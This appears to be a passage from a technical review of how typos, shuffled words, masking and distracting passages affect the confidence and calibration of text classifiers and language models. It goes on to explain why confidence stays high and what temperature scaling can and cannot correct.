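The effect of noise depended heavily on which words were damaged. Damaging the words that people had marked as important did the most harm up to very high noise levels, while damaging words chosen by gradient did more harm than damaging random words only at the 5% level. Once all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were damaged, further noise made little difference until almost nothing was left intact. The share of damaged words is therefore a crude measure of damage. At the higher levels, masking also becomes a destructive transformation, so the original label is no longer a fair test of accuracy, and entropy on the film reviews should be close to 0.69.

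The dropout measure followed much the same pattern as softmax entropy, so it gave little extra warning. If training has made nearly every version of the network assign high probability to the same wrong answer, averaging over the versions won't reveal the mistake.

### Typing errors in current decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of a new kind of classifier called a decision model. A program sends it a text, a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. Several companies released open versions within weeks. Like BERT, these models have to choose an option, but they can answer new questions without retraining.

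Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five open decision models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. The audit swapped or replaced characters in up to 20% of the longer content words but protected words like "not" and "never", so the right answer stayed the same. The tasks were e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), HANS (the same task, but with sentence pairs whose shared words suggest a wrong answer) and triage (how urgently an invented patient needs care). These are the results for the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B:

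| Task | Words with typos | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that changed | Change in ECE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5% | −2.0 | 2% | +0.001 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| e-SNLI | 10% | −6.7 | 9% | +0.008 (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| e-SNLI | 20% | −10.0 | 17% | +0.030 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| HANS | 10% | −2.7 | 12% | +0.060 (0.01 to 0.10) |
| HANS | 20% | −13.3 | 27% | +0.069 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
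| Triage | 20% | −1.3 | 3% | −0.011 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

Only one of the six intervals excludes zero, so it is unclear on most of these tests whether typing errors worsened this model's calibration.

ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so ECE and accuracy together put an upper limit on mean confidence. On clean HANS text, the model had 66.3% accuracy, 87.6% mean confidence and an ECE of 0.213. With typos in 20% of words, accuracy would be about 53% and ECE about 0.28, so mean confidence could be at most about 81%. It would have fallen by at least 6 points while accuracy fell by 13. If the model was still overconfident at every confidence level, as the clean figures suggest it was before, confidence fell by close to 6 points, about half as much as accuracy. This is only a rough estimate, because the typo test used fewer texts than the clean one, and at the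 top of the ECE interval confidence might not have fallen at all.

Larger models changed their answers less often. On e-SNLI with typos in 20% of words, Tev1-0.8B changed 17% of its answers, Tev1-4B and Clef-Flash-9B each changed 8.3%, and Nimble-9B changed 5.0% (the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters). These figures don't show whether the models' confidence fell appropriately when an answer did change.

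Delaunay also found that misleading word overlap hurt calibration more than typos did. Tev1-0.8B's ECE on clean HANS pairs was 0.213, three times the increase that typos caused. Tev1-4B's ECE on clean pairs was only 0.030.

The output these models label "confidence" differs from the probability of the answer. In four of the five models it's a rescaled entropy, so probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 produce a "confidence" of 0.632. Delaunay's calibration figures use the probability.

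A company might let software act on a decision model's answer when its probability is above some threshold, and send the rest to a person. The company would choose the threshold on test data so that, for example, 95% of the accepted answers are right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested such thresholds on Jev and an open model called Laya. Thresholds calibrated on clean text no longer achieved the target accuracy when the text contained ordinary typing noise. This is evidence of overconfidence in the range where it matters most to users. If confidence had fallen in step with accuracy, the software would have accepted fewer answers, but their accuracy would have stayed close to the target.

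Brom also tested typos designed to cause errors and found that a single one could overturn an answer that had a probability of 0.9999. An accidental typo would presumably do this much less often.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests models that take several kinds of input together, such as images, sound and text, and corrupts one or more of them. As corruption increased, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its mean confidence barely changed, from 99.7% to 98.5%. With two inputs corrupted, average accuracy was about 61%, yet all eight models with available token probabilities had a mean confidence of at least 78%. It is unclear whether corrupted text alone would produce such a large gap.

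### What a model can read

How far a model's confidence should fall depends on how much of the text it can still read, which may differ from how much people can. For example, people can decode l33t spellings such as "ln7311193n7" with a little effort, but BERT's accuracy dropped steeply on them.

The opposite can happen too. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, wanted to make exam questions hard to copy into a chatbot. They inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark, so the question looks normal on screen but a model receives the word "the" as six tokens, three of which are noise. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was as follows:

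| Invisible characters after each visible one | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| One | 88.5% | 57.5% |
| Three | 70.6% | 2.2% |

With three invisible characters after each visible one, three quarters of what the model receives is random. If those characters were visible, most people would probably find the text close to unreadable, yet DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems. On equally damaged text, confidence of about 70% would have been justified for DeepSeek-Reasoner and about 2% for Qwen3-30B. Zhuo and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether either model's confidence was justified.

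Visible noise usually reduced accuracy more than invisible noise. Inserting one capital A after each character cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%, lower than inserting two. This happened because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, often merged the single A with a neighbouring letter. When Zhuo and colleagues forced it to keep every character separate, the anomaly disappeared. A model's accuracy on noisy text can therefore depend on how the tokenizer splits it.

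Accuracy on corrupted text also depends on the prompt. When an invisible character followed each visible one and reasoning mode was off, Qwen3-30B often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. It was right about 50% of the time when it did this and 33% when it didn't. Adding one worked example of such a rewrite to the prompt raised overall accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. A probability measured before the rewrite might be too low for the answer that follows.

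Even with ordinary typing errors, a model's confidence should drop by different amounts on different tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages, with typos modelled on real keyboards. At the highest noise level, seven typos for every ten words, the OLMo models lost less than 10 points of accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen models' accuracy on mathematics problems fell from about 40% to 27%, even though the typos left all the numbers intact. A 10-point drop in confidence might be about right for the first task and too small for the second.

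The type of spelling noise affects both accuracy and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the diffusion model that *Unsure but Certain* tested, confidence separated them better under real human misspellings (AUROC 0.633) than under transposed characters (0.575).

### Misleading content

Typing errors mostly take information away. Other noise adds information that is wrong or irrelevant, and a model can read it perfectly well.

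*Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2020) compared character and word noise in an early reading comprehension experiment. The researchers altered the paragraph that held the answer to a question but left the answer unchanged. One method replaced a quarter of the characters with symbols that look identical to people. Another replaced a quarter of the words with words of similar usage, which turned "microscopic conservative forces" into "insects conservative troops". People judged that 65% of the paragraphs with replaced words kept their meaning.

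Models trained on clean text were least certain when characters were changed. Among models trained on altered text, replaced words caused the most high-confidence errors, and Wu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants confident mistakes should replace words. This may be partly because replaced words caused more errors overall, since training on altered text greatly reduced the errors from changed characters but had no significant effect on those from replaced words.

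*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) added whole passages without changing the question. It used distractors that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Across 11 sets of tasks, one such distractor lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. In a separate test with up to ten distractors, the entropy of the models' output rose steadily with the number of distractors, which Lee and colleagues interpret as falling confidence.

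Confidence fell, as it should, but Lee and colleagues' measure makes it hard to say by how much. They scored each response by the entropy of its ten most uncertain tokens. A longer response has more tokens to draw from, so this score will tend to be higher even if the model is no less sure on average. They also found that models reasoned for longer when distractors were more similar to the question, so length might account for some of the rise in entropy. Uncertainty during the reasoning can also disappear before the final answer.

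Stated confidence changed differently in *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied systems that look up passages and give them to a language model along with the question. The model first saw only a passage supporting the right answer, then the same passage with two others that were irrelevant to the question, related to it but unhelpful, or in support of a wrong answer. *NOVA* tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on two sets of questions.

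Irrelevant and related passages raised average stated confidence, although they contained nothing that helped with the question. They also increased calibration error (ECE) and worsened ranking. With irrelevant passages, AUROC fell by 8.6% for the Llama model and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model. With contradictory passages, stated confidence was about the same as with the good passage alone, although the models should have become less sure after reading two incompatible answers. These passages harmed calibration the most, increasing ECE by 31.6% and 35.1%.

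Liu and colleagues suggest that extra text inflates confidence even when it's useless. Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, since the two studies used different models, tasks and added passages, and output entropy and stated confidence can indicate different levels of confidence even in one model. Measuring both on the same questions, with the same distractors, would show whether the models' probabilities reflect uncertainty that their stated confidence doesn't.

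There is less evidence on how typing errors affect stated confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses typos as one method of attack, but an attacker looks for the changes that do the most harm. We can learn from such attacks how fragile stated confidence is, but very little about how accidental typos affect it on average.

### Direction of change by model and noise

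The table shows which way confidence moved in each experiment that gives some indication of it. In experiments that measured entropy, a rise in entropy counts as a fall in confidence.

| Models | Noise | Measure | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, mostly | Typing errors and synonyms | Entropy | Fell, often about as fast as accuracy | Marjanović and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | Most noise, on film reviews | Entropy | Fell only slightly | Marjanović and colleagues |
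| BERT | l33t, on film reviews | Entropy | Held or fell slightly | Marjanović and colleagues |
| BERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, OPT | l33t, masking and unknown-word tokens, on HateXplain | Entropy | Rose | Marjanović and colleagues |
| Reading-comprehension models trained on clean text | Look-alike characters | Entropy | Lower than with replaced words or paraphrases | Wu and colleagues |
| Tev1-0.8B | Typos in 20% of words, on HANS | Estimate from ECE | Probably fell, more slowly than accuracy | Delaunay |
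| Gemini 2.5 | Corrupted inputs of several kinds | Output probability | Almost held | *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* |
| Reasoning models | Up to ten distractors | Entropy | Fell | Lee and colleagues |
| Two 8-billion-parameter models | Irrelevant or related passages | Stated confidence | Rose | Liu and colleagues |
| Two 8-billion-parameter models | Contradictory passages | Stated confidence | Held | Liu and colleagues |

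## Why confidence stays high, and why noise types differ

Typing errors usually lowered confidence, word salad barely changed it, and some kinds of noise raised it on hate-speech posts. An explanation of overconfidence has to account for these differences as well as the high confidence itself. Researchers have proposed several explanations: that networks extrapolate towards certainty, that they fall back on a default answer, that they represent unfamiliar inputs much like familiar ones, and that damaged text still contains the cues a model relies on. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and some of it doesn't apply to text.

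### Extrapolation towards certainty

Many neural networks combine weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network becomes almost certain of some answer if one scales its input up far enough, for example by multiplying the brightness of every pixel. The argument has three steps:

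1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.
2. Multiplying an input by a growing number α moves it outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and come back. Since there are only finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
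3. In that last region, the gap between two logits is α times a fixed number, plus a constant. Unless the leading labels happen to tie, the gap grows without limit and the softmax takes confidence towards 100%.

Suppose there are two labels and the gap between their logits in the last region is 2α − 1. Confidence is then 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 3 and 99.998% at α = 6. If the logits are divided by a fixed temperature above 1, confidence still reaches these levels, but at larger values of α.

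Hein and colleagues checked this on four image classifiers. They measured mean confidence on ordinary test images and on noise images made from shuffled or random pixels. Separately, they looked for the smallest α that brought confidence on random images to 99.9%.

| Training images | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Median α for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
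| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

Scaling worked every time, as the theorem requires. Without scaling, all four classifiers were less confident on noise than on real images, but still badly overconfident, since confidence on noise should be about 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. The theorem doesn't explain this overconfidence, because it applies to inputs very far from the training data, not to ordinary noise.

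The theorem also needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) that images, text and audio all have limited ranges. The limit is strict for text because a language model looks up each token in a fixed table of vectors. A misspelled word produces different entries from the same table, so typing errors can't make the vectors grow without limit.

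### A ceiling on the gap between logits

Even if damaged text did produce very large numbers early in a transformer, they would not easily reach the output. GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that transformers often use, isn't the reason. Although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that a GELU network diverged on both sides of its training data.

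Normalisation stops the growth. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the last steps of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. After the final block, an operation called LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the numbers that represent the text so far and divides them by their standard deviation. It then applies a fixed, learned rescaling, and a matrix turns the result into logits. Multiplying every number by ten before LayerNorm also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so the logits hardly change.

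Classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa usually bound their final features differently, by passing them through the tanh function, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. In both designs, the features are bounded and the weights are fixed after training, so the gap between any two logits cannot exceed some maximum G.

That puts a ceiling on confidence. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit, z₁, gives

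p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)) + … + e^(−(z₁ − z_N)))

Confidence is highest when every rival is as far behind as possible. Each of the N − 1 gaps is then G, and

confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−G))

| Largest gap G | 2 labels | 3 labels | 50,257 tokens (GPT-2's vocabulary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.99% | 30.5% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.99% |

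*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) deliberately imposes such a ceiling. During training, it rescales the logit vector to a fixed length of 1/τ, where τ is a number the researcher chooses. Every logit then lies between −1/τ and 1/τ, so G is at most 2/τ. The paper proves that the training loss can't fall below ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−2/τ)), which is the same formula expressed as a loss. With ten classes and τ = 1, the minimum loss is about 0.80, which corresponds to a confidence of at most 45%.

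Ordinary transformers have no such tight limit. RoBERTa's mean confidence of 94.6% on meaningless MNLI text requires a logit gap of only about 3.6. If a classifier has 768 features between −1 and 1, and its weights for two labels differ by 0.02 on average, the gap can reach about 15, which allows confidence above 99.9999%. The ceiling rules out the runaway growth that Hein and colleagues describe, but it is too high to prevent overconfidence.

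The position of the normalisation also matters. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one LayerNorm anywhere in a network keeps its average output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and train to convergence. In their tests on small networks, those without LayerNorm continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those with one soon levelled off. They also proved that some networks with LayerNorm can fit the training data well and still have unbounded outputs. When LayerNorm comes immediately before the logits, as in GPT-2, the arithmetic alone guarantees a ceiling on the logits, however training went.

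LayerNorm also gives a transformer a way to lower its confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found "entropy neurons" in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons add large values in directions that the final matrix maps to almost zero, so they barely affect the logits directly. But the added values increase the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides everything else. All the logits shrink together, so confidence falls and the answer usually stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues studied these neurons on ordinary and repeated text, and it would be worth checking whether misspellings activate them.

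### Reversion to a default answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the extrapolation theorem. As inputs became less like the training data, their networks' predictions drifted towards one constant answer, which was close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input.

The best prediction a classifier can make without using the text is the share of each label in the training data. If 90% of the training texts are positive, always predicting "positive" with 90% probability gives an average log loss of 0.33. Predicting 50% gives 0.69, and predicting 99% gives 0.47 because the loss on each negative text is so large.

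The researchers tested eight datasets, including one of Amazon reviews, which they classified with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training set. As unfamiliarity increased, the main network's predictions moved closer to the best constant answer. The trend had exceptions, including inputs designed to fool a network.

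In image networks, the cause seems to be that the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens at each layer. Training makes each layer respond strongly to a narrow range of patterns, and an unfamiliar input mostly falls outside that range. Eventually the constants that the network adds at each layer dominate the output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues fed an all-zero signal into a late layer and found that these constants alone produced roughly the best answer possible without seeing the input. A final LayerNorm would restore a weakened signal to its normal size, so the process must work somewhat differently in transformers that have one.

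Their result implies, though they did not measure this, that the confidence a model drifts to under heavy noise depends on the balance of its training labels. With N balanced classes, confidence falls to 1/N. With a 90/10 split, it settles near 90%. In the 90/10 case, a model with 98% confidence on clean text would become slightly less confident as noise increased, but a model with 75% confidence on difficult clean text would become more confident, so its average confidence would rise with noise. Whether that confidence is justified depends on the test data. If the test labels have the same 90/10 split, the model is right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated, though its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If they are balanced, it is right half the time and overconfident by 40 points.

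A model's default prediction doesn't always reflect the whole training set. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, varying only the answers to questions that the original model knew little about. When those answers were spread evenly over A to D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards 25% for each letter. When half were B and half were C, the predictions drifted towards 50% for each of those two letters, even though the answers to familiar questions were still evenly spread.

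They also trained models to judge whether an answer was correct. When every unfamiliar training example was a correct answer, the model's verdict on unfamiliar test examples approached 100% "correct". When they were all incorrect, the verdict approached 100% "incorrect". This is direct evidence that a model's default can be near certainty. But the test questions were unfamiliar because of the knowledge they required, and their text was intact.

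Generative models seem to default to word frequency. Stolfo and colleagues report that, when very uncertain, a language model moves towards giving each token a probability that matches how common it is in text. This means low confidence in any one token across a whole vocabulary, but it could still produce misleading confidence figures on multiple-choice questions. If "A" were six times as common as each of "B", "C" and "D", rescaling the four probabilities to sum to one would give "A" a confidence of 67% on text the model couldn't read. These frequencies are invented, and the effect on damaged text is another deduction.

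Reversion fails most clearly on word salad. MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so confidence should have fallen towards 33%, but it stayed near 95%. One possible reason is that shuffled text isn't very unfamiliar by the standard of Kang, Setlur and colleagues. A small model that ignored word order couldn't tell a shuffled sentence from the original.

### Overlap with familiar inputs

Two inputs that look quite different can produce almost the same numbers in a network's last layer. If one is familiar text and the other is noise, anything the model calculates from those numbers, including its confidence, will be nearly the same for both.

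Pearce and colleagues estimated how much of the problem this overlap causes. They trained an image classifier on one dataset and used four others as unfamiliar images. Here AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so a perfect score is 100%. They then divided up the shortfall:

1. They used the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the uncertainty score. Averaged over five training sets, AUROC was 88.4%.
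2. They divided the logits by ten and calculated entropy again. This helps if confidence is so close to 100% that the computer rounds it off and can't rank the images. AUROC was still 88.4%, so rounding wasn't to blame.
3. They replaced entropy with a measure of how near an image's last-layer features were to the clusters that training images formed. AUROC rose to 92.6%. They attribute this gain of 4.2 points to extrapolation, because the new score catches images that lie outside the clusters but in regions where the softmax is confident.
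4. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, since these images lay among the training images and no score based on the last layer could pick them out.

| Training images | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but its other figures require 10.7.)

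Overlap was the larger cause on average, but extrapolation was the larger cause on the two simplest datasets. The estimate for overlap is the error left over after the other estimates, so if the clusters described the training images poorly, some of the resulting error would count as overlap. The estimate for extrapolation includes some confusion between unfamiliar images and familiar but ambiguous ones.

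When Pearce and colleagues repeated the test on different datasets with a network pretrained on a large, general image collection, AUROC was 99.5% with ordinary entropy and almost no overlap remained. This makes it harder to explain RoBERTa's confidence by overlap, because RoBERTa also had extensive general training. However, the image test compared whole datasets with unrelated content, such as pets and satellite photographs. A shuffled sentence has the same words as the original, so the two may well stay close together even in a network that separates pets from satellite photographs perfectly.

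Pearce and colleagues also offer a simplified formula that helps to explain why noise lowers confidence at all. If a network spaces its N labels evenly, then

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−s(1/(N − 1) + c)))

where s is the strength of the last-layer features and c measures how well their pattern matches the closest label, with 1 for a perfect match. With three labels, s = 4 and c = 1, confidence is 99.5%. Halving the strength reduces it to 90.9%, and halving the match instead reduces it to 96.5%. Noise images usually have weaker features, less familiar patterns, or both.

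In a transformer with a final LayerNorm, s stays nearly constant, so noise can lower confidence mainly by reducing c. If s is large, even a poor match can produce high confidence (99.99% when s = 10 and c = 0.5). This might be one reason confidence stays so high on word salad, but the formula rests on strong assumptions, and Pearce and colleagues tested it only on images.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why replacing words with synonyms has so little effect. They didn't measure the distances between a model's word vectors, but they expect those for "intelligent" and "clever" to be close together, so that swapping one word for the other barely changes what the later layers receive. In that case, high confidence after the swap would be reasonable.

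### Cues that survive the damage

A classifier may not need most of the information that corruption destroys. Gupta and colleagues tested this by reversing their word-salad experiment, training RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences and testing it on normal ones. On MNLI, it scored 84.56%, compared with 87.31% after normal training. Guessing would score about 33%, so training on shuffled sentences gave 95% of the usual improvement over guessing. On the other four datasets, scores were at most 4.7 points lower than after normal training.

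Word order was therefore barely needed to do well on these datasets. If a normally trained model also relies mainly on which words are present, it will treat a shuffled sentence much like the original, with similar confidence. The experiment doesn't quite prove that normally trained models rely on this, because a model could learn to use word order when it is available. RoBERTa was also pretrained on a great deal of normal text before it was trained on the shuffled examples, which may have helped it when it was tested on normal sentences.

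Gupta and colleagues' comparison of eleven models on MNLI supports the same conclusion. Averaged over the transformations, the share of answers that stayed the same ranged from 67.1% for the smaller BERT to 75.8% for an older recurrent network. A recurrent network with no language-model training kept 73.5% of its answers. These models differ in design and pretraining, but they all trained on MNLI, so cues in the dataset are a plausible explanation. In SNLI, for instance, words like "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with the label "entailment".

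Surviving cues explain unchanged answers better than they explain high confidence. On MNLI, deleting half the words changed more of RoBERTa's answers than shuffling did, and replacing that half with random words changed even more. This fits the explanation, since deletion removes more cues than shuffling and random words add misleading ones. But confidence was about the same in all three cases. Where the answer changed, the original cues had presumably lost their effect, yet the model was just as confident in its new answer.

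The training procedure plausibly explains why confidence stays high. Every training text had a correct label, and the usual loss rewards putting as much probability as possible on that label. Training did not penalise high confidence on texts with no correct label, so the model was under no pressure to learn how to handle weak or random cues.

A model can be well calibrated on clean text and still rely on such cues. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) tested five models on eight datasets and counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if the three words that influenced it most were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, all five models had an ECE of just 0.01, but 92% to 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts.

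Bihani and Rayz go further and argue that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their evidence for this is weaker. They report an ECE of 0.45 for RoBERTa on film reviews, where it scored about 94%. A model that is nearly always right can only have such a high ECE if it is severely underconfident, whereas the RoBERTa model that Gupta and colleagues trained on the same reviews had 99.75% mean confidence. Their definition also counts "awesome" as a shortcut to "positive", although the word is positive. The AG News result is still a useful warning that confidence based on individual words can match accuracy while those words are reliable, then stay high when damage to the rest of the text makes them unreliable.

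Models can also learn to use the noise itself as a cue. Marjanović and colleagues suspected that models might have learned from disguised insults in HateXplain, such as "h0e", to link digits inside words with abuse, but their checks found little evidence for this. A more direct test would be to use l33t spellings for harmless words in neutral posts and see whether the model's answers move towards "hateful".

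### Which explanation fits which noise

Runaway extrapolation doesn't explain the high confidence on any of the common kinds of text damage. The table lists the explanation that seems most likely for each kind.

| Damage | Likely explanation | What it predicts | Has anyone tested the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Surviving cues | Confidence stays high | Partly. Training on shuffled text shows that the words are enough, but not that normal models use only the words |
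| Deleting unimportant words | Surviving cues | Confidence stays high | Partly. Most answers survive, but confidence is also high where they change |
| Deleting words at random | Reversion to a default | Confidence moves towards the label mix as cues disappear | No |
| Masking | Reversion to a default | The same | No. Confidence usually fell, as it should with balanced labels, but it rose on HateXplain |
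| Typing errors | Loss of some cues | Confidence falls gradually, and faster when important words are hit | No. The direction fits most results |
| l33t spelling | Noise as a cue | Confidence rises if the training data link such spellings to one label | Yes, on HateXplain, and the checks didn't support it |
| Synonyms | Overlap | Confidence changes little | No |

Masking removes a word entirely, whereas a model may still recognise a misspelled word from its remaining letters and the words around it. If it does, it can still use the word as a cue for the label, and its confidence need not fall. If it doesn't, the fragments the tokenizer produces from the misspelling may happen to resemble cues for another label. The same share of damaged words can therefore lower a model's confidence in one text and leave it unchanged in another.

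To separate several of these explanations, researchers could train two copies of a sentiment classifier, the first on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and the second on a 90/10 split, then mask more and more words at random. If reversion is the main cause, confidence should settle near 50% in the first copy and 90% in the second. If surviving cues are the main cause, both copies should stay confident until the words that indicate sentiment are gone. Researchers could also apply the density measure of Pearce and colleagues to the last layer to check whether the masked reviews still lie among the intact ones.

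## What temperature scaling can and cannot change

People usually try temperature scaling first on an overconfident model, because it needs no retraining and adjusts only one number. It changes confidence by the same rule on every text. This can correct a model that is too confident on average, but if an intact review and a garbled one produce the same logits, they still have the same confidence after scaling.

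### How it works, and why answers stay the same

With each logit divided by a positive number T, the softmax formula becomes:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_N / T))

At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As T grows, they all approach 1/N. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1.

The examples used to fit T should be ones that the model didn't train on. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain, the usual choice is the T that maximises the log-likelihood of the right answers, which is the same as minimising the average log loss:

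loss(T) = −(1/n) × (ln p_T(y₁) + ln p_T(y₂) + … + ln p_T(yₙ))

Here p_T(yᵢ) is the probability of the right answer to example i at temperature T. An answer given with 99% confidence has a log loss of 0.01 if it's right and at least 4.6 if it's wrong. Raising T slightly increases the loss on most right answers and greatly reduces it on confident mistakes. The best T balances these two effects.

Mattei and Loureiro proved that this loss has a single lowest point as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the examples, so a simple search will find it. If the model makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and scaling would make the model completely certain of every prediction. This could easily happen with a small set of clean, easy examples. They suggest keeping T from going below 1 as one safeguard.

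There are other ways to choose T. One can match mean confidence to accuracy, or minimise ECE directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

Temperature scaling also works when a company's software returns probabilities but no logits. One raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have square roots of 0.949 and 0.316, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25.

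Temperature scaling never changes the model's answers. Suppose option a has a higher logit than option b. Dividing both logits by T keeps a's logit higher, because T is positive. The exponential function preserves that order, and the softmax divides both results by the same sum, so a is still more probable than b. This holds for every pair of options, so the most probable option and the accuracy stay the same.

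Temperature scaling therefore does not correct wrong answers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), for example, tested language models on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures did not increase the number of correct answers from either Gemma-31B or Qwen2.5-72B. They reduced ECE for Gemma-31B and made less difference for Qwen2.5-72B, which started with a lower ECE.

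Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, multiplies the list of logits by a fitted matrix and adds fitted constants, so it can mix the scores of different options. Mattei and Loureiro also proved that temperature scaling is the only correction of this form that never changes an answer (apart from adding the same number to every logit, which the softmax ignores). A method that is more flexible than temperature scaling and leaves every answer alone therefore has to be nonlinear, such as a network that chooses a separate T for each text.

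### An example with two options

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives its chosen label a logit 4 higher than the other label on every review. With two options, confidence depends only on this gap:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

At T = 1, confidence is 98.2%. If the model answers 93.5% of clean reviews correctly, fitting T by log-likelihood gives 1.5, which lowers confidence to 93.5%.

Now suppose typing errors cut accuracy to 60% but the gap stays at 4. Confidence at T = 1.5 is still 93.5%. To bring it down to 60%, one would need

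T = 4 / ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 4 / 0.405 ≈ 9.9

| Reviews | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 1.5 | At T = 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, gap of 4 | 93.5% | 98.2% | 93.5% | 60.0% |
| Noisy, gap still 4 | 60% | 98.2% | 93.5% | 60.0% |
| Noisy, gap down to 2 | 60% | 88.1% | 79.1% | 55.0% |

The larger T corrects confidence on the noisy reviews but makes the classifier underconfident by 33.5 points on the clean ones. If the gap falls to 2, the right T for the noisy reviews is about 4.9. The T fitted on clean text would still be right only if the gap fell to about 0.6.

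*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the same limitation in general terms: a T fitted on one dataset works poorly on others.

For some noise, no value of T can fully correct overconfidence, also. If accuracy on the two labels fell to 45%, confidence would still be 50% even with an infinite T. When text has no meaning left, confidence should be close to 1/N, so the ideal T is infinite. Using that T would also remove all the information from confidence on readable text.

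### When scaling changes the ranking

With two options, temperature scaling can't change how answers rank by confidence. A larger gap between the two logits means higher confidence at every temperature T, so the order of the answers stays the same, and so does AUROC. This also holds for rescaling a single score, such as stated confidence. A stated 95%, for example, has log odds of 2.94, and halving them gives 81%. Every answer at 95% moves to 81% and still ranks above every answer that started lower.

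With three or more options, two texts can swap places:

| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.427 |
| Text B | 5, 4, −9 | 0.731 | 0.532 |

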